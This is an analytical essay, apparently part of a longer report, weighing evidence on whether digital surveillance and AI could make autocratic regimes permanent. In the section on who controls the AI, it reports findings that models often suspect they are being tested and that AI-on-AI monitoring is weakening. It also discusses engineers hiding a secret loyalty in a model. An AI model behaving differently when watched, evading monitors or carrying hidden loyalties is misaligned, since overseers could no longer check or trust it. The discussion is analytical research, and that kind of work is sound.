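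He tested this by comparing changes in counties that got the system early with those in counties that had yet to complete it. Spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 4% to 12% more in the early counties. In the second phase, the number of political prisoners almost doubled in the pilot counties relative to the others, an increase of about 0.1 arrests per county each year against an average of 0.13. Welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly. By Xu's estimates, the first phase added about 29 million yuan to a county's annual security spending and took about 41 million yuan from welfare and agriculture.

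These counties were keeping order for less money, but the state as a whole may not have been. The central government paid for most of the Golden Shield, and that cost does not appear in the county budgets. The evidence on arrests is stronger, because the two groups of counties had followed almost identical trends before the cameras arrived, and Xu found no sign that the ministry had chosen the pilot counties for their past political arrests. Its main weakness is that human rights groups compiled the list of prisoners and will have missed some.

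The difference in arrests had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that people had learned to hide from the system, but he could not tell which from his data. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, report a similar pattern for everyday obedience in China. Surveillance made people more compliant at first, but the effect weakened as they got used to it and revised their view of the risks. If this is common, a study that covers only a system's first few years will overestimate its long-term effect.

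In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) compared autocracies between 2001 and 2017. They scored each government every year by combining six ratings by country experts on practices such as filtering the internet and monitoring social media. When a regime's score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing an anti-government protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. The average chance was 58%, so most of these regimes could still expect protests.

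Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings rose with digital repression, even as protest fell. This fits Xu's finding on arrests. In Egypt, the government installed spyware on dissidents' phones and used what it learned to decide whom to arrest. It detained at least 33 opposition figures as a result. The tools help a regime find its victims, so it can use more violence with less risk of provoking the wider public.

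### Longer rule

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues claim that digital autocracies have become "far more durable". Their essay, *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, was first published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 as "The Digital Dictators". They report that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted almost 25 years since. Of 91 dictatorships in power between 2000 and 2017, 37 collapsed, and the survivors had used more digital repression on average.

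The same three political scientists are much more cautious in their working paper. When they compared different regimes with each other, each additional unit of digital repression was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average risk of 3.7%. That would be a large reduction, but the result was not statistically significant under two other standard methods. When they compared each regime with itself over time, the effect was close to zero and not significant.

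The second comparison gives better evidence of cause. China has more digital repression than Mozambique, but it also has a richer state and a stronger ruling party, and comparing the two countries cannot fully separate the effects of these advantages. Comparing China with its own past removes the differences between countries that stay constant over time. The lack of an effect in this second comparison does not support the essay's confident claim. The tools may still help, since only 41 regimes in the sample collapsed and a modest benefit would be easy to miss.

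The rise from ten years to 25 doesn't show that digital tools prolong autocratic rule either. Many of the regimes in power after 2000 had already ruled for decades, mostly without digital tools. Coups also became rarer. They ended about a third of the autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2000 but only 9% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017, and internet filters seem unlikely to be the main reason for that.

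Tunisia fits the essay's argument poorly. Its old regime had the third-highest average score on Frantz and colleagues' scale, behind North Korea and Turkmenistan, but protesters overthrew it in 2011. The regimes in Sudan, Bangladesh and Syria were also among the twenty highest scorers. Sudan's fell in 2019 and the other two in 2024, all after the data end.

Surveillance of the public could still help some regimes last longer, because protests have become a greater danger to regimes than coups. Protests brought down 23% of the regimes that fell between 2001 and 2017. Caplan dismissed public dissent as a minor threat to totalitarian rulers, and Sandberg found that most dictators fall to the people around them, but a regime can outlive its leader. An ordinary autocracy that could reliably prevent large protests would remove one of the main threats to its survival. The evidence so far is that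 digital tools make protests somewhat less common but fall far short of preventing them.

Both Chinese studies compare places that have had the same ruling party throughout, so neither can show whether digital repression keeps a regime in power longer. Beraja and colleagues can show that a city with more police AI has less unrest, but not that the Communist Party will rule for longer because of it.

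### Newer systems

The data in these studies end in 2017 or 2020, before language models could do much police or censorship work. The studies therefore cannot test Amodei's suggestion that an AI system might read everyone's messages and list the disloyal.

By then, deep learning had started to help, and sometimes replace, the thousands of party and police workers who censored the Chinese internet by hand, according to Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*. They add that it made censorship cheaper and harder to notice. Making censorship less noticeable matters because obvious repression can backfire. When Saudi Arabia arrested well-known online activists, searches for their names increased and their followers became more hostile to the government. When China blocked Instagram during the Hong Kong protests of 2014, some users installed software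 to get around the block and then discovered other forbidden material. A language model that removed only the most dangerous posts might avoid provoking people, though that is a guess from older evidence.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared how six governments developed and used AI systems for policing, surveillance and related purposes. The systems include China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang, Russia's Sfera, Israel's Lavender and the licence plate readers that Flock Safety supplies in the United States. The researchers expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found many of the same ones in both. For instance, governments gave the police data collected for ordinary administration, and rules meant to prevent misuse had gaps.

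Sania and colleagues also found that human oversight often failed because the people using a system did not follow the procedures for checking it. The argument that AI would remove the need for obedient humans assumes that those humans restrain a government until machines replace them. If officials already accept a system's output without checking it, some of that restraint may disappear much earlier. However, Sania and colleagues relied on public documents about secretive systems and did not measure whether any of the six systems helped a government stay in power.

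### From decades to permanence

If the most favourable estimate is correct, one more unit of digital repression cuts an autocracy's yearly risk of collapse from 3.7% to 2.4%. A regime whose risk stayed at 2.4% would last much longer on average, but it would still have almost no chance of surviving for a thousand years.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Average time until collapse | Chance of lasting a century | Chance of lasting a thousand years |
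|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (the average in the data) | 27 years | 2% | Less than one in a billion |
| 2.4% (with one more unit of digital repression) | 42 years | 9% | Less than one in a billion |
| 0.07% | 1,400 years | 93% | 50% |

Real regimes' risk of collapse varies, and a few may already be much safer than average. But to be 95% confident that any group of them had reached the bottom row, with a yearly risk no higher than 0.07%, a researcher would need to observe about 4,300 years of rule without a single collapse. That could be twenty regimes each lasting more than two centuries. Frantz and colleagues' entire sample contains roughly 1,100 years of rule, with 41 collapses.

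The same data cannot rule out permanence under more advanced AI, because every regime in the sample depended on human soldiers and police.

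## The argument that autocracies would stay fragile

Replacing human soldiers and police with AI could remove the people who most often bring dictators down. Sceptics reply that the dictator would still be badly informed and would come to depend on whoever built and ran the AI. He might still have foreign rivals, and a disaster that is unlikely in any one year can become likely over a thousand years.

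### The dictator's dilemma

The dictator's dilemma is that the more subjects and officials fear a ruler, the less he can learn about what they really think. An autocrat wants to silence his opponents, but he also needs to know how angry the public is, because hidden anger can turn a small protest into a revolution, as it did in East Germany and Tunisia. The political scientist Henry Farrell explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) that this is why autocracies run opinion polls that only officials may read.

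Officials also hide information. Central governments use economic statistics as an easy way to monitor local officials, which gives those officials a reason to falsify the figures. *Juking the Stats* examines this problem in China.

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI would turn autocrats' habit of gathering all information in one place from a handicap into an advantage. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace disagreed. They thought machine learning was very unlikely to correct data that people had falsified for political reasons, and might make the errors worse. For instance, if police search a district because a program rates it disloyal, they will make more arrests there, and the arrests will seem to confirm the rating. In a democracy, open criticism has some chance of breaking such a loop. Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility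 claims".

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, has since tested part of the argument. He scored ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that the accuracy of AI censorship falls as repression increases, especially during political crises, when a government needs it most. People who censor themselves leave the AI few examples of dissent to learn from. More data of the same kind hardly helped. According to Farrell, adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped a good deal, because people there wrote things that Weibo users would not.

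In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026) thinks foreign data is less useful than that, because people inside China use puns and code words that rarely appear on Western platforms. He advises Chinese users of those platforms to write plainly so that the censors cannot learn the code. Chinese companies still need human reviewers for ambiguous posts.

Caplan argues that free neighbours endanger a totalitarian state, but Yang's result suggests that they may also supply the data its censors need. A world government would have no free country to take that data from. A commenter on Farrell's article recalled the old joke that after communism conquered the world, the Soviets would keep Finland capitalist so that they knew what things should cost. But Yang's findings date from July 2023 or earlier, so they may not hold for current language models, which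 learn from text written all over the world.

Another objection is that AI cannot reliably identify dissidents. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) point out that any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, and lowering it to catch more real opponents also flags more innocent people. If a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand will be a threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of computing power can solve this problem.

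That goes too far. If each check's errors were independent, a second check on the people flagged would leave about 100 innocent people under suspicion, and a third would leave about one. In practice the errors would overlap, since someone whose phone records look odd for an innocent reason may have odd bank records for the same reason. A regime can also accept the false alarms, as the authorities in Xinjiang did with their mass detentions. False alarms are most serious for a ruler who needs the public's goodwill.

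China's digital controls did not prevent protests during the pandemic. A phone app gave each person a green, yellow or red code that determined where they could go. In 2022 officials in Henan Province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. That November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns, and on 7 December the government dropped most restrictions. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that the movement had grown for months despite heavy online censorship.

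Still, the Chinese Communist Party remained in power. Iran's rulers also kept power in January 2026, when millions joined the country's largest protests since 1979. Street cameras had already failed to make women obey the dress code. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than thirty thousand people. It stayed in power despite bad information because it still had men willing to shoot.

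Defenders of the AI argument can also reply that automated monitors don't distort their reports out of fear, as officials do. A provincial governor may hide a bad harvest to save his career, but a program can estimate the harvest from satellite images without relying on him. This should help most with things that cameras and sensors can measure directly, and less with opinions, which people will go on hiding. But the people who build and buy the program still have superiors to fear, and a minister who dislikes one forecast can order another. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to suppress alerts when their leaders demand stability and to exaggerate threats when they demand vigilance.

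Bad information could still shorten a regime's life by leading to bad decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression gives a dictator more to lose if he falls, so he prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones and makes more mistakes. AI that was both loyal and competent would free him from that choice. However, another commenter on Farrell's article doubted that a regime needs especially good data, because the Chinese party has ruled since 1949 without it. Researchers could test the value of automated monitoring by comparing how often mass protests surprise autocracies that rely on it and autocracies that don't.

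### Who controls the AI

Few rulers could build an AI army themselves, so most who replaced their officers with one would depend instead on the engineers who built and ran it. The developers might build in limits of their own, or the operators might turn the army against the ruler. If alignment failed, the army might not reliably follow anyone's orders.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states rely heavily on threats, but nobody can jail or frighten an AI agent, and it may be able to copy itself across a border. They rely on loyalty to the nation or the party too, which he thinks an AI agent could only simulate. He also expects AI to leave more citizens redundant and disaffected.

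Finnveden and colleagues, though, require only that AI systems reliably act on a ruler's goals, not that they feel loyal. They suggest that AI could be more single-minded than people, who also want things like status and survival. Veitch notes that an AI system can't be punished, but he doesn't weigh this against the ruler's ability to retrain or delete a faulty one. He mostly assumes that autonomous AI will prove impossible to align. But he is right that a dictator would lose a safeguard by replacing human officials with AI, because an official who has stopped believing in the regime may still obey out of fear, whereas fear would not make a misaligned AI system obey.

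The ruler would therefore want proof that AI systems were aligned before he armed them, and Finnveden and colleagues propose using simulated crises to provide it. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models often suspect they are being tested, so good behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence of how they would behave in a real coup. A regime also cannot simply have one AI system watch another, because the institute finds that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Finnveden and colleagues' best reply is that developers may learn to read an AI system's thoughts directly, which could expose a disloyal system even if it behaved perfectly in every test.

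A recent American court case shows that suppliers can refuse a government. Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. When the company refused to relax these terms, the Department of War (the Pentagon) excluded Claude from its supply chain as a national security risk. On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

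The court's reasons apply to any government that buys AI. Anthropic restricts how Claude can be used both through its contract terms and by training restrictions into the model, and the judges noted that the trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an ongoing military operation overseas. That left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

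On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In late November, Morse (2026) expected the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

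A would-be dictator would most want AI for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In a dictatorship, an AI company that refused to allow these uses could not expect to sue the government and might not survive. But seizing the company would not remove the restrictions from its model. The ruler would need engineers to do that, and he would have to trust them not to leave some restrictions in place or add a secret loyalty of their own.

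A ruler with an AI army would have fewer people to worry about. Feldstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, lists help with disloyal subordinates as one of AI's three main advantages for autocrats. A secret police force can watch a few hundred engineers far more closely than a whole officer corps. Yet an engineer who altered the master copy of a model could turn the entire army against the ruler at once. Contests could show how serious this danger is. One team would hide a loyalty in a model, and another would try to find it without the builders' help. If the searchers almost always won, a ruler could get by without trusting his engineers.

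### Whether one country is enough

Finnveden and colleagues' confidence that an institution could last for millions of years applies to one that already dominates the world, or one that most of the great powers agree to create. A single closed country with nuclear weapons would be much easier to set up. Caplan now thinks North Korea might last almost indefinitely as such a country, and 80,000 Hours includes the permanent loss of one large country to totalitarianism among its scenarios.

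AI would help such a country with one half of Caplan's dilemma, since AI systems could do research using every foreign journal with no risk that they would emigrate. The danger of falling behind its neighbours could get worse, because they would have AI too. If their economies started out the same size as a stagnant country's and grew 2 percentage points a year faster, they would be about seven times as large after a century. If AI raised the difference to 10 points, they would be nearly 14,000 times as large. An arsenal that deters a country seven times as rich might not deter one with thousands of times the resources, particularly if Amodei is right that better AI could find submarines and disable warning satellites. The closed country would have to keep up in AI, which would require its own supply of advanced chips or foreign suppliers willing to sell them.

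Deterrence would also have to keep working. Even a 0.1% annual chance that a war ended the regime would mean a 63% chance over a thousand years. Veitch adds that borders offer little protection against hackers and AI agents operating from abroad.

North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, so its example covers only twenty years. Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China also had nuclear weapons, and both regimes changed from within after their rulers died. A closed state would therefore need AI to prevent change at home and nuclear weapons to keep foreigners out. One such state might well last for centuries, but it could be permanent only if no rival ever found a way to disarm it. The best evidence on whether a rival could do so would come from military technology, such as whether submarines can stay hidden as AI improves.

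### How long a regime could last

Robin Hanson, an economist and colleague of Caplan's at George Mason University, argues that an AI that never dies need not keep the same values. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) responds to *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill argued that a group might use AGI to take over the world and fix its values permanently. Hanson notes that cities, firms and nations have no natural lifespan either, yet their values often change a great deal. He adds that software, which is also immortal, "consistently rots".

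Immortality doesn't produce a takeover either, since many immortals could compete with one another. Hanson thinks MacAskill's argument requires a single AI system that very quickly becomes more capable than the rest of humanity combined, which Hanson considers unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the Earth would probably meet alien competitors in about a billion years, so its rule would not literally last forever, though this would hardly help the people living under it.

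These objections are stronger against MacAskill's short version of the argument than against Finnveden and colleagues' long one. Finnveden and colleagues agree that a system without a lifespan can still drift, so they propose keeping snapshots of loyal systems and retesting constantly. Old software also fails largely because the hardware and programs around it change, and a world government could slow those changes. Hanson's doubt about the takeover is harder to answer, because Finnveden and colleagues mostly assume that the regime is already dominant.

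In the forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an evolutionary psychologist argues on biological grounds that such a state would not last forever. Humans would keep evolving under the regime, and any inherited trait that helped people to resist it and have more children would spread. A ruling family would also change over the generations. An AI ruler with fixed values would be "static and brittle", and its subjects would eventually find a weakness in it. If it could adapt fast enough to stop them, its values would change too, and the original regime would not be permanent.

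Someone in the same discussion replied that multicellular animals have kept their own cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, despite the constant threat of cancer. A regime might also control who had children, or engineer people to be docile, as Caplan feared. Evolution is also slow. The psychologist asks how oppression could last more than a hundred generations, or roughly 2,500 years, but a regime that lasted for many centuries would already count as stable totalitarianism. The dilemma about AI is more serious, but it assumes that a system cannot change its methods without changing its goals, and nobody yet knows whether that is true of advanced AI.

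Another historical objection is that regimes survive by changing. The psychologist pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party changed its policies dramatically from Mao to Deng to Xi Jinping. If the party needed that flexibility to stay in power, a regime that never changed its policies would be less likely to last. Another participant answered that the party's claim to unlimited power never changed.

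Simple arithmetic shows how much AI would have to achieve. Suppose a regime could fall in four ways: foreign attack, elite defection, popular revolt or a failed succession. Each has an independent 1% chance of ending the regime in any year. The median lifespan is the time by which half of such regimes would have fallen.

| Causes of collapse that remain | Total risk each year | Median lifespan |
|---|---|---|
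| Four, at 1% each | 3.9% | 17 years |
| Three, at 1% each | 3.0% | 23 years |
| Two, at 1% each | 2.0% | 34 years |
| One, at 1% | 1.0% | 69 years |
| One, at 0.07% | 0.07% | About 1,000 years |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. If AI eliminated defection, revolt and the succession problem, half of these regimes would still fall within 69 years, a shorter time than the Soviet Communists ruled. For the median survival time to reach a thousand years, the regimes would also have to cut the risk of foreign attack to about a fourteenth of its former level. And if reliance on AI created a new danger, such as a 1% yearly chance that someone hacked the army, the median would drop to 34 years.

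But the risk of collapse need not stay constant, because a regime could use each decade in power to make the next one safer, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest. Suppose the risk starts at 4% a year. If it halves every twenty years indefinitely, the regime has about a 30% chance of never collapsing. The speed of the decline matters because most of the danger comes early. Halving every ten years would raise the chance to about 55%, while halving every fifty years would reduce it to about 5%.

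This works only if the risk can keep falling towards zero. If it stops at some minimum, however small, the regime will eventually fall. Such a minimum could come from a flaw in every copy of the AI or from a foreign arsenal that the regime can't destroy. With a minimum of 0.07% a year, a regime that got through its dangerous early decades would have an even chance of lasting another thousand years.
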